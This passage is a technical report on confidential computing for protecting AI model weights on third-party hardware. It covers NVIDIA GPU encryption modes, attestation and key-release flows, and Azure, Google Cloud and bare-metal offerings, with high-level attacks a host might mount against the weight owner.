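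The hardware was available before the software that could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that gives up to eight GPUs to one CVM and encrypts the NVLink traffic between them. But in its release notes that month, NVIDIA limited the B200 to one GPU per CVM and called the restriction temporary. A customer reported on the forum that NVLink did not appear in a CVM with eight GPUs. Later in the same thread, a user confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

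Corvex, a cloud company, began using encrypted traffic between GPUs in production on B200 servers on 3 March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, which summarises the company's announcement. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software list the B300 for both as well. NVIDIA's test with Qwen 3.5 ran on a B300 server in CC mode. The model's 397 GB cannot fit in one B300, so the test must have spread the weights over at least two GPUs.

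With this software, NVIDIA requires the operator to put every GPU on the server into a confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A model owner who needs only four GPUs on an eight-GPU server therefore has to pay for all eight, but this arrangement also keeps other customers off those GPUs.

Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Protected PCIe left unencrypted. Someone probing the wires should therefore find ciphertext, whether the GPUs are exchanging activations or copying weights. The public evidence comes mainly from NVIDIA and from operators using the feature. They have shown that GPUs can run a large model with encryption on, but nobody in these accounts tapped the link to check that the data was unreadable.

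### Racks of 72 GPUs

NVIDIA also sells racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs across many servers, so they can work on one model almost as if they were in the same machine. With 288 GB each, the 72 GPUs have about 20.7 TB of memory, enough to hold a three-trillion-parameter model several times over. In April 2026 NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI was running some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on these racks (GB200 and GB300 NVL72) at Google Cloud. NVLink traffic in these racks leaves the server and passes through cables and separate switch units. These are easier to reach than the traces on a circuit board, so leaving the traffic in plaintext would be a larger concession than it was on Hopper.

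NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026). Google Cloud was extending the support to its GB300 rental instances. The support came at least six months after OpenAI began serving ChatGPT from racks of this kind.

The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA aims at frontier developers. The host rents the developer a dedicated server with no hypervisor, and the developer manages all the software on it. NVIDIA says that the developer verifies this environment itself and keeps the host outside the trusted boundary. An intruder could no longer attack the model through the hypervisor, but the host would still control the building, the power supply and the hardware.

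Bare metal may be the main way to use the Grace racks confidentially. Their processor is NVIDIA's own Grace, an Arm design, but the CVMs described so far depend on AMD or Intel processors, the only ones NVIDIA lists for its confidential containers. Without a CVM, something else has to protect the weights in the CPU's main memory. Sina mentions hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control, but does not say whether Grace encrypts that memory. If it does not, a technician with an interposer could read the memory.

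NVIDIA describes its next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. When the system launched at the CES trade show in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus and is the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. Each GPU's NVLink bandwidth doubles to 3.6 TB per second, so the encryption hardware must handle twice the traffic.

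Google Cloud has announced bare-metal instances with Vera Rubin, according to *Google NVIDIA Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion*, a report from the company's 2026 conference. This does not mean that it offers them in a confidential mode. The Rubin systems that Sina lists in the October extension are smaller, with eight GPUs and x86 processors.

| System | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink traffic | Status by late 2026 |
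|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 | Plaintext | NVIDIA has released the software |
| B200 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Corvex reports production use |
| B300 servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted | NVIDIA has released the software and tested a large model |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Not stated | Not stated | NVIDIA has announced support; Google is extending it to rental instances |
| Rubin NVL8 servers | Not stated | Not stated | NVIDIA has announced support |
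| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Announced; no confirmed confidential rental |

Even after a driver is released, a model owner can rent the configuration only if the host buys suitable servers, installs the right firmware and offers the whole machine to one customer.

### Traffic between servers

NVLink encryption ends at the edge of the server or rack. A trillion-parameter model on H100s needs at least two servers, and the data between them travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the usual data-centre networks. The network cards belong to the host, and confidential computing treats them as untrusted. Software in the CVM therefore usually encrypts the data, for example with TLS, and copies it to a shared buffer where the network card can fetch it, as Gu and colleagues explain. The host can record or delay the traffic but sees only ciphertext.

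CC mode does not by itself encrypt traffic between servers. It protects data moving between the GPU and the CVM, but the CVM's own software controls what goes to the network card. An owner who ran ordinary multi-server software without an encrypted connection would expose plaintext activations, and possibly weights, to the host, even if every GPU had passed attestation.

On an ordinary cluster, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read GPU memory directly, without passing the data through the CPU. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Instead, the sending GPU encrypts each block of activations for its own CVM, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The receiving CVM decrypts it and encrypts it a third time for the receiving GPU.

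How much this matters depends on where the owner splits the model. If each layer passes on 16,384 two-byte numbers, it sends about 33 KB per token. When the first server holds the first half of the layers and the second server holds the rest, that 33 KB crosses the network once per token. At 1,000 tokens a second, that is 33 MB per second, which even the slow path can carry easily. If the owner instead splits every layer across both servers, and the model has 100 layers with two exchanges per layer, computation has to pause for the network 200 times per token. The owner can therefore run a large model confidentially over several servers, but has to keep the frequent exchanges inside each server.

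TDISP, the standard for admitting a device to a CVM's trusted area, applies to any PCIe device, so a network card that supported it could in principle join the trusted area and remove some of the copying. The card's firmware would then become part of the trusted computing base. Racks of 72 GPUs reduce the need for a trusted network card, because a whole copy of the model fits within one NVLink system and the network carries only prompts, answers and the encrypted weight files.

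### Storage and offloaded caches

Serving software also moves data out of the GPU when the GPU's memory runs short. Most of this data is the key-value cache, which holds results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache usually goes to the server's main memory, where it can stay inside the protected area if the software puts it in the CVM's private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how NVIDIA's system for moving memory pages automatically between CPU and GPU encrypts and authenticates each page as it passes through the bounce buffer. Weights that the owner stores in main memory can move the same way.

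Software written for ordinary servers may need changes to run in CC mode. Programs often register a region of main memory so that the GPU can access it directly, which NVIDIA does not allow in this mode.

Disks and remote cache servers are outside the protected area. Gu and colleagues say local disks are usually protected with Linux's standard disk encryption, which runs inside the CVM and encrypts data before it reaches the drive. A cache on another server needs an encrypted connection and, if that server uses the data in plaintext, its own CVM. A plaintext cache would mostly expose users' conversations, but its entries are activations multiplied by some of the model's weight matrices. A host that also had those activations could solve for the matrices with the same algebra as an eavesdropper on NVLink.

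## Attestation and the release of the weight key

The protections inside and between GPUs are useful only if they are switched on in the machine that receives the weights. The host decides which virtual machine to start and which mode to put the GPUs in, and a remote model owner can't see either choice. So the owner withholds the key to the weights until a verifier has checked evidence about the machine. A key broker then releases the key if the verifier's result satisfies the owner's policy.

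### One key release from start to finish

Suppose a model's owner wants to serve it from a host's server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a 2026 design for running proprietary models on other people's machines. The details of the key exchange come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The owner packages its serving program and signs the package with its own key. It encrypts the weights with a data key K and writes a release policy, which lists the program, guest operating system, firmware and GPU settings it will accept.
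2. The owner uploads the encrypted weights to the host's storage. The host can copy the file but doesn't have K.
3. The host starts a CVM and attaches the GPUs. The CPU hashes the CVM's initial contents, so a host that alters the guest system also changes the hash.
4. Software in the CVM asks the broker for K. The broker replies with a nonce n, a random number that it uses only once. The CVM generates a new key pair and keeps the private half in its own memory.
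5. The CPU produces a report containing the CVM's hash, the firmware versions and the debug setting. The report also has 64 bytes that the CVM can fill in, and the CVM uses them for H(n ‖ pk), a hash of the nonce and its new public key. The hardware signs the report with a key that a chain of certificates traces back to Intel. The nonce stops the host from replaying a report it recorded last month, when the machine still ran approved firmware.
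6. Each GPU signs its own report, which also includes n, with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. Here the nonce stops the host from submitting a report that the GPU made before the host changed its mode or firmware.
7. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, compares the measurements with the expected values, and signs a token with its own key. The token has an expiry time, so the host can't keep a pass and use it later.
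8. The broker checks the token against the owner's policy, encrypts K with the CVM's public key, and sends it.
9. The CVM recovers K, decrypts the weights in its private memory, and loads them onto the GPUs through the encrypted path.

The host carries every message between the CVM and the broker, so if the nonce were the only protection, the host could forward a fresh, valid report from the CVM and read the reply itself. The new key pair prevents this because only the CVM has the private key needed to decrypt the reply. If the host substitutes its own public key, that key won't match the hash in the signed report.

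According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. It therefore covers only the machine's state at that moment. If someone finds a serious firmware flaw a week later, the running CVM still has the weights in memory, and the owner of the weights has to shut down the CVM or demand new evidence.

### What a GPU report proves

A GPU report is a signed list of measurements. According to a user's account in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver forwards the nonce to the GPU System Processor, which returns the report. The verifier must then decide whether the measurements are acceptable.

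The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which are files of expected values for each release of the driver and of the vBIOS, the GPU's built-in firmware. NVIDIA signs these files and hosts them outside the customer's infrastructure, so a compromised data centre can't replace them unnoticed. The verifier reads the version numbers, downloads the two matching files, and checks their signatures before comparing the values. It also checks NVIDIA's certificate status service, using the standard OCSP protocol, to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved.

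Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a group of Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU has its own identity number and its own entries, including these:

| Entry in the sample | Value | What it tells the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Which driver RIM applies |
| vBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which firmware RIM applies |
| Measurement result | Success | The measurements match the RIMs |
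| Debug status | Disabled | The GPU is not in a debugging state |
| Report nonce matches | True | The GPU made this report for this request |
| Certificate status | Good | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate |
| OCSP nonce matches | True | The "good" status is not a recording of an older answer |

In this sample, the certificate for the GPU's signing key expires on the last day of 9999, while the certificates for the reference files expire in late 2027. Expiry would therefore not stop an attacker who extracted a GPU's key. NVIDIA would have to learn of the theft and revoke the certificate, and the verifier would have to check for revocation.

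An old release with a known flaw can still match the RIMs, but the result includes the version numbers, so the owner can set minimum versions in its key-release policy. Only the CPU's report identifies the program that will handle the weights, which is why Intel describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete.

### NVIDIA's remote service and local verification

The owner can send GPU reports to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the comparison in the cloud and returns a signed token. NVIDIA runs the service inside an attested enclave. The service collects the caller's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA can learn which GPUs a customer is attesting and roughly where.

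With local verification, software on the customer's side makes the comparison, but it still fetches reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA's cloud, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. A server with no outside connection therefore can't complete the standard check, whether local or remote, which is a difficulty for the isolated networks described in the draft SL5 standard.

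NVIDIA labels the remote option "most secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label makes sense if the alternative is a verifier running on the machine it is checking, because a remote owner can't trust a "pass" from that verifier unless the CPU's report also shows that the verifier's code is unaltered. But a local verifier on the owner's own server can judge the evidence as well as NRAS can. With either one, the owner relies on NVIDIA to certify the GPUs, sign the reference values and decide what to revoke.

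Intel's attestation service normally passes GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), and it issues no token if NRAS is down. If NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel now offers a local verifier that avoids the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. For a model owner, an outage at NVIDIA would mostly affect new or restarting servers, since those already running have their keys.

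### Tying every part to the same machine

Genuine reports may describe different machines. Suppose the host's server A runs the approved CVM but has its GPU in a mode that exposes data, while server B has a correctly configured GPU. When the CVM requests a report from its GPU, the host, which carries the request, redirects it to server B. Every signature is valid and every nonce is correct, but the weights would go to the GPU in server A.

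Sending the same nonce to every part shows only that they all answered the same request, so the host could still mix parts from different machines. To prevent this, the CVM has to establish that the GPU that signed the report is also the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session, and the CPU's report has to cover that result. This works because a GPU elsewhere would not have the session keys.

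Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose a standard token for this purpose in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. They work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, and the draft covers CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token has a field stating whether all the components are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The owner should release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. The field is optional, so a cautious owner would need a policy that rejects tokens without it.

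The draft assumes that the set of GPUs never changes after the CVM starts, so the platform has to block the host from plugging in another GPU. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which is a serious limitation for frontier models because they have to be split over several GPUs.

The switches between GPUs also need checking, especially on Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, where the switches handle plaintext. The combined token that Intel documents covers the CPU and up to eight GPUs but has no entries for switches, so an owner using it on such a server would have to check the four switches separately.

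Even a report firmly bound to one machine may not identify the program requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers. Its CVM covers a whole server, and the hardware measures only what is present at launch. Two programs started later on that server have identical attestations, so either could request the other's secrets. The company's fix ties the key to a specific program and its launch options. The options matter because an approved program started with different ones might write its memory to a log.

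### Who runs the verifier and holds the key

In the example, the broker releases K because the verifier signed a token. If the host runs the verifier, it holds the signing key and can sign a "passed" token containing its own public key, with no CVM or GPU involved. The broker will then encrypt K with that public key, and the host can decrypt it. If the host runs the key store instead, it can skip attestation and use K directly. An owner that lets the host run either one is therefore trusting the host's promise again, however good the hardware is.

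Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "assurance-breaking" placement of the key service among their risks. They apply the term to any case where a party other than the owner holds the key and only software rules protect it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. It separates the role of "key-release authority" from that of the machines' operator, but this helps only if a different organisation fills each role.

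| Who runs the verifier | Who holds the key | Can the host get the key without passing attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Host | Yes, through either one |
| Host | Model owner | Yes, by signing a false token |
| Intel or NVIDIA | Host | Yes, by using the key store directly |
| Intel or NVIDIA | Model owner | No, unless it breaks into one of them or defeats the hardware |
| Model owner | Model owner | No, unless it breaks into the owner's systems or defeats the hardware |

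The owner has the most control when it runs its own broker. The usual open-source choice is Trustee, which combines a verifier and a key broker. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* shows that whoever sets it up maintains the reference values and separate policies for CPU evidence, GPU evidence and access to secrets. NVIDIA's *Attestation* specifies that Trustee must run in a trusted environment, which for a model owner means away from the host. By default, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS. However, an error in how the owner's broker checks signatures could let a malicious program pass.

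An owner that doesn't want to build a verifier can use Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service. It checks the CPU evidence itself, gets a result for the GPUs from NVIDIA, and puts both results in one signed token. An owner using Intel's CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs already has to trust both companies, so the service adds no new party to trust. The owner still needs to keep the key somewhere outside the host's cloud.

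The weight key can be held in a hardware security module. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises platform with NVIDIA that releases keys from such a module only after a combined check of CPU and GPU. Fortanix describes joining the two reports in a single certificate beforehand. A hardware module prevents an administrator from copying the key out, but an administrator who can change its release policy can still make it release the key to the wrong program. Who administers the module therefore matters more than its hardware. In the version of NVIDIA's design that uses plain virtual machines, the model provider loads its keys into an "on-prem" key system. If that means the customer's own site, the key is held on the premises of the party the model owner is guarding against.

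The key service can also run inside a TEE on the host's machines, as RAND's SL4 benchmark effectively requires. Losing power is then a problem because it erases the protected memory, and some TEEs have no private storage that survives a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that never shuts down, which they admit complicates the engineering.

Wherever the key service runs, they recommend logging every decryption. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. An intruder would then have a few minutes to attack it instead of the whole year, but servers would take longer to recover from a crash.

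### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

The June 2025 white paper describes a general design for confidential inference and does not claim that Anthropic runs its models this way. In this design, a small program inside a TEE fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The program has no network connection of its own and can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to ordinary software on the host, which passes messages to the storage service, the key service and the users.

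The host controls the ordinary software that launches the protected program. The model owner can't rely on the host to launch the right program, so the key service has to check which one is running before releasing the key. The tunnel limits where a compromised program could send the weights, but the host controls the other end and could collect anything that came out. The program's code therefore has to be incapable of sending decrypted weights through the tunnel.

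The weights can be decrypted on either the accelerator or the CPU. If only the accelerator can obtain the key, the CPU forwards ciphertext, and nothing on the CPU side needs a TEE. If the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, as happens with NVIDIA's GPUs, both need a TEE. The paper's accelerator-only option would be considerably safer for the weights, because a break in AMD's or Intel's CVM would no longer expose them, but it would need a GPU that can attest itself to a key service and decrypt the weight file on its own.

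Approving the software takes two checks, one on the source code and one on the compiled program. The owner and the host can share the source privately, or publish it so that users can inspect it too. The program works with many different models, so it should rarely change, and each audit stays useful for longer. The compiled program is harder to trust, since whoever compiles it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer three solutions:

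- Each party compiles the source independently and confirms that the results are identical, bit for bit. Every stage of the build has to be reproducible for this to work.
- Analysts compare the compiled program with its source, using specialised tools.
- The parties use a program that a third party has built and that others have already checked.

They also advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries the program needs. The machine that compiles the program is an attractive target because malicious code inserted there ends up next to the decrypted weights. They cite a 2016 security talk showing that build tools for Intel's earlier enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

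The paper distinguishes flaws in the components an owner buys from mistakes the owner makes in combining them. The mistakes deserve more attention here because even perfect hardware would not prevent them.

- The host may keep an old version of the owner's program that has a known bug. It launches that version, passes attestation honestly, receives K and then exploits the bug. A nonce is no defence, since the evidence is fresh. The owner has to remove the old version's hash from its policy as soon as it finds the flaw.
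- If the policy accepts a program in debug mode, the host can watch it decrypt the weights.
- All traffic reaches the program through the host, so a bug in how it reads a web certificate or a network address could let the host take it over.
- Weight files are so large that they can exceed the safe limits of a cipher. AES-GCM allows about 69 GB in one message, so a 1,000 GB model needs at least 15 messages, each with a different IV.
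- A host can store the encrypted file for years and decrypt it if someone later steals the key or breaks the cipher.

For SL5, RAND recommends employing a team to look for unknown flaws in all these components, and the paper repeats this advice. Few companies other than the largest developers could afford such a team.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In May 2026 NVIDIA released version 1.0 of a reference architecture that combines these pieces. NVIDIA says the architecture is meant to let frontier developers deliver encrypted models to sites that their customers control, which makes the customer the host.

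The architecture uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that starts each Kubernetes workload in its own small CVM. A report therefore covers a single workload, which avoids the ambiguity in Confidential AI. As NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains, an agent inside the CVM gathers the evidence and sends it to the broker, which passes it to an attestation service. That service checks the evidence against stored reference values and can consult NRAS or Intel Trust Authority. Another component in the CVM receives the key and gives it to the serving program.

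The customer's administrators still run Kubernetes, so the design has to limit what they can do with it. An agent in the CVM enforces a fixed policy that blocks them from opening a command line inside a running program, which Kubernetes normally allows. The CVM also downloads and unpacks the program itself instead of using a copy unpacked by the host. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the weight key must stay out of Kubernetes' secret store and off any disk the host can read. Ordinary settings that Kubernetes passes to a program remain untrusted, and NVIDIA warns that an application relying on them may be open to attack.

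NVIDIA describes the release as ready for production in regulated industries, while Red Hat's version was still a technology preview for GPUs. But the release leaves the choice of key store to whoever deploys it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* excludes the key vault from the open-source components and calls for a hardware-backed product, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* treats an external key system as the operator's choice, outside the scope of the release. A customer could therefore follow the architecture and either have the model owner hold the key or run the key store itself, but only the first arrangement would keep the weights from the host.

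Existing tools for distributing software can also ship weights this way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes experimental work with the Tinfoil community that packs weights into encrypted container images, the format that cloud software already uses.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for stating where and when someone else's machine may decrypt a set of weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that it came as a preview specification with a software kit and a suite of 91 tests. The exchange resembles the example above. The workload gets a single-use challenge, and its evidence ties that challenge to a measurement of the program and a transport key. The workload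 must provide GPU evidence only if the model's builder asks for it.

The model's builder can also withdraw access later. This can prevent the next key release, but it doesn't by itself erase weights that a running machine has already decrypted. To cut off a running machine, the builder would need the approved program to shut down on command or to request the key again at regular intervals.

The public demonstration is weak evidence that the standard protects anything. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence, so passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written. OPAQUE reports that it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This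 is better evidence, but it comes from the company itself.

Every system in which a signature unlocks the weight key has a more basic limit. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges that physical attacks on these chips are real and does not claim to have solved the problem. Because the host keeps the chips in its own building, the owner still depends on the host being unable to extract a signing key from them, however well the owner places its verifier and key store.

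## What Azure and Google Cloud offer, and what the host still controls

A model owner can attest only the machines that a host offers. Azure and Google Cloud offer confidential virtual machines (CVMs) with one NVIDIA GPU each, which is too little for a frontier model. For larger models, Google has announced confidential computing on racks of 72 GPUs, which it will rent as bare metal, without a hypervisor.

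| Product | GPUs | CPU protection | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | 1 H100 | AMD SEV-SNP | West Europe and three US regions | Generally available |
| Google Cloud A3 | 1 H100 | Intel TDX | 3 zones, in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio | Generally available since 31 July 2025 |
| Google Cloud G4 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | AMD SEV | 36 zones in Asia, Europe and the US | Generally available since 7 August 2026 |
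| Google Cloud A4X Max, confidential mode | 72 GB300 GPUs in a rack | Not established | Not announced | Announced in October 2026 |

Microsoft lists one family of confidential GPU machines, in one size. Its H100 has 94 GB of memory, enough for less than a quarter of the weights of Qwen 3.5, the 397-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's tests. Microsoft first offered the machine as a trial in November 2023, and in *Preview* (2023) it promised better protection against access by the hypervisor and "other host management code". At general availability, Microsoft recommended the machine for small-to-medium models such as Llama 2 and the speech recogniser Whisper, according to D365 Hub's *General Availability*, a copy of the company's announcement. NVIDIA wrote at the time that the machine was starting in two regions, and the price tracker Cloud Mercato lists four.

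Microsoft's list contains no Blackwell machine. Sina names Azure among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but does not say on which GPUs.

Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out joining its confidential GPU machines into clusters, so an owner can't get around the one-GPU limit by renting several machines. Customers also can't reserve A3 capacity in advance. The one-GPU limit comes from the clouds' products, not NVIDIA's hardware, since NVIDIA supports confidential computing across eight B200s or B300s with encrypted NVLink.

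### The weaker CPU protection on G4

The G4 combines a newer GPU with plain SEV, an older form of CPU protection. SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory, but the hypervisor still controls the table that maps the machine's pages to physical memory.

Suppose an intruder who controls the hypervisor poses as a customer of the model and requests a harmless file from a program in the virtual machine. Just before the program sends the file, the hypervisor remaps the file's address to the page holding the weight key. The CPU decrypts that page for the program, and the program sends it to the intruder. SEV-SNP prevents this by recording in hardware which guest page each physical page belongs to.

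Google Cloud offers SEV-SNP only on its N2D machines, which don't take GPUs. A G4 customer is therefore fairly well protected against an administrator who copies memory, but much less so against someone who controls the hypervisor. The G4's GPU encrypts traffic to its own memory, which the A3's H100 does not, but the A3 is still the better choice for keeping weights from the host's software.

### The parts that the host supplies

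Confidential computing removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, but on a public cloud the host still writes some of the software that must be trusted. A CVM starts from virtual firmware, the program that finds and launches the operating system. It may also have a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that records what a computer loaded at startup and signs the record.

| Component | Azure | Google Cloud | What the customer can do |
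|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Microsoft's | Google's | Check its hash, but not replace it |
| Privileged layer inside the CVM | Microsoft's paravisor | None | Check its hash, but not replace it |
| Virtual TPM | Inside the CVM, in the paravisor | Outside the CVM, in the hypervisor | Do without it on A3 |
| Attestation service | Azure Attestation | Google's own, or Intel Trust Authority | Replace it |
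| Key vault | Azure Key Vault or Managed HSM | Cloud Key Management Service | Replace it |

Azure's paravisor is a small program that runs inside the CVM, beneath the customer's operating system and with more privilege. It lets ordinary operating systems run in a CVM with few changes. It can also read the operating system's memory, so a back door in the paravisor would expose the weights even if AMD's hardware worked correctly. In 2024 Microsoft published the source code of a newer paravisor, OpenHCL. Customers can read that code, but to rely on it they have to verify that the paravisor in their CVM was built from it, which requires a reproducible build and a matching hash.

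The paravisor also changes how attestation works. When the CVM starts, the paravisor requests a report from the AMD chip. The report includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. The virtual TPM then signs the responses to the model owner's challenges. The owner's nonce normally goes to Microsoft's software, not AMD's hardware, so the evidence is sound only if the paravisor has kept the TPM's private key secret.

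On Google's A3, the CVM can request a report containing the owner's nonce directly from Intel's hardware, so the owner doesn't have to rely on Google's virtual TPM. Google also signs reference values for its virtual firmware. The owner can use these to confirm that Google released the firmware, but can't rebuild it from source to find out what it does.

The G4 is harder to verify because a virtual machine under plain SEV cannot request this kind of report while it is running. The evidence about the CPU side comes instead from the virtual TPM in Google's hypervisor, so an intruder who controlled the hypervisor could tamper with the machine and then produce evidence that it was intact. An independent verifier would not help, because it would be checking evidence that the host had produced. In *Verifiable, private AI*, a Google announcement (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), the head of the start-up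 Vertebrae cites a need for hardware-signed attestation of both CPU and GPU as a reason for choosing G4. That is accurate for the GPU but hard to reconcile with plain SEV for the CPU.

Both clouds offer a convenient default in which the host checks the evidence and holds the key. In June 2026, Google made Intel Trust Authority generally available as an alternative verifier for Confidential Space, a service in which several parties can combine data without showing it to each other or to Google. In the same announcement, Google extended Confidential Space to H100s. Intel's verifier replaces Google's, but Confidential Space runs the customer's program on an operating system image that Google supplies, so Google's code still runs alongside the decrypted weights.

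Customers of Google's managed Kubernetes can run each G4 server in a cluster as a CVM. Because the CVM covers the whole server, the owner has to distinguish the approved program from any other on the same server, a problem Confidential AI described.

### Settings and updates under the host's control

The host also prepares the hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* divides the work between several roles. In its example of a cloud provider that supplies a finished virtual machine, the customer doesn't handle the steps that put the GPU in confidential mode. The GPU signs a report of its state, so the owner of the weights can check the result, but the owner needs the host to correct a wrong setting.

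The host also controls firmware updates. In August 2026, Google Cloud's release notes listed a vulnerability in the firmware for Intel TDX, which protects the A3, and said a fix was in progress. Only Google can install that fix. The model's owner can raise the minimum firmware version in its key-release policy, but then restarted servers can't get the key until Google has finished. If the owner keeps the old minimum, the policy will still release the key to machines with a known flaw.

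A firmware update can also break an owner's verifier. In October 2025, an update changed the format of the attestation reports from Google's SEV-SNP machines, and Google warned that software written for the old format might fail. Those machines have no GPUs, but an owner running its own verifier for any cloud faces the same risk and has to update the verifier whenever the host changes the evidence.

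Google can keep some confidential virtual machines running during maintenance by moving them to another server, but it does not support this for A3 or G4. Maintenance that needs the server therefore stops the model, and the owner's key service has to approve the replacement before the weights can load again.

### What a larger customer can get

Apple got more from Google than Google's public products provide. Apple runs part of Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for its phones and computers, on Google's servers. Lugani and Narjala describe a combination of Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs that neither the A3 nor the G4 offers. Apple and Google also developed an open-source host stack, so outsiders can inspect software that Google normally keeps closed.

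The arrangement is meant to protect users' requests, but it is also relevant to weights because the same host software sits beneath the CVM in both cases. It suggests that the closed components on ordinary instances are Google's choice, and that a customer with enough bargaining power can ask for more. Lugani and Narjala do not say whether other customers can rent the same configuration.

A model owner that runs its model on a customer's servers, or rents whole servers and installs its own software, has another way to get code it can inspect. NVIDIA's design for Confidential Containers starts each Kubernetes workload in its own CVM, and NVIDIA names the exact version of each component. The virtual firmware is a 2025 release of EDK II, an open-source project, and the CVM's kernel is Linux 6.18.5. An owner can compile both, calculate the hashes that a correct CVM should report, and reject any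 CVM that reports different ones. The design uses no proprietary paravisor, though parts of NVIDIA's driver and libraries remain closed.

### Confidential Bare Metal

NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026. The model owner rents a whole server and runs everything above the firmware, whereas a CVM customer runs one virtual machine on a server that the host operates.

The main gain is that the host's hypervisor, virtual firmware, paravisor and virtual TPM are gone, so the owner no longer needs to trust or audit them. The owner does need to secure the physical server's firmware, including the boot firmware and the management controller, both of which the host controlled before the rental began. If the host installed altered boot firmware, that firmware would run before the owner's operating system and could undermine it. Sina reports that the product includes cryptographic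 attestation but doesn't say whether it covers the boot firmware and management controller as well as the GPUs.

A CVM also differs in how it handles devices, because the CPU blocks every device from its private memory unless the CVM admits that device. On an ordinary bare-metal server, the owner's operating system has to set these limits. A cloud server usually contains a network card that the host programs, and a configuration mistake could let that card read main memory.

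#### What protects the CPU's memory

The weights and their key pass through the CPU's main memory on the way to the GPU. Confidential Bare Metal has no confidential virtual machine (CVM) by default, so the protection of that memory depends on the processor.

NVIDIA supports the mode on servers with eight Rubin GPUs and AMD or Intel processors. AMD and Intel server processors can encrypt all of main memory even when no virtual machine is running, so someone who removes a memory module can't read it elsewhere. Software on the server can still read the memory, because the CPU decrypts it for whatever program requests it. An owner who also wants protection from that software can start its own CVMs on the rented server, under a hypervisor it controls.

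Grace, the Arm processor in the GB300 racks, doesn't have that second option, because Arm's equivalent of TDX needs a feature that first appeared in a later generation of Arm's server cores than the one Grace uses. It is not established whether Grace encrypts its main memory in some other way. VentureBeat called the Vera Rubin rack the first to provide confidential computing across CPU, GPU and NVLink together. If that is right, the missing part in the earlier rack was probably the Grace CPU, since the Blackwell GPUs already had confidential computing and encrypted NVLink.

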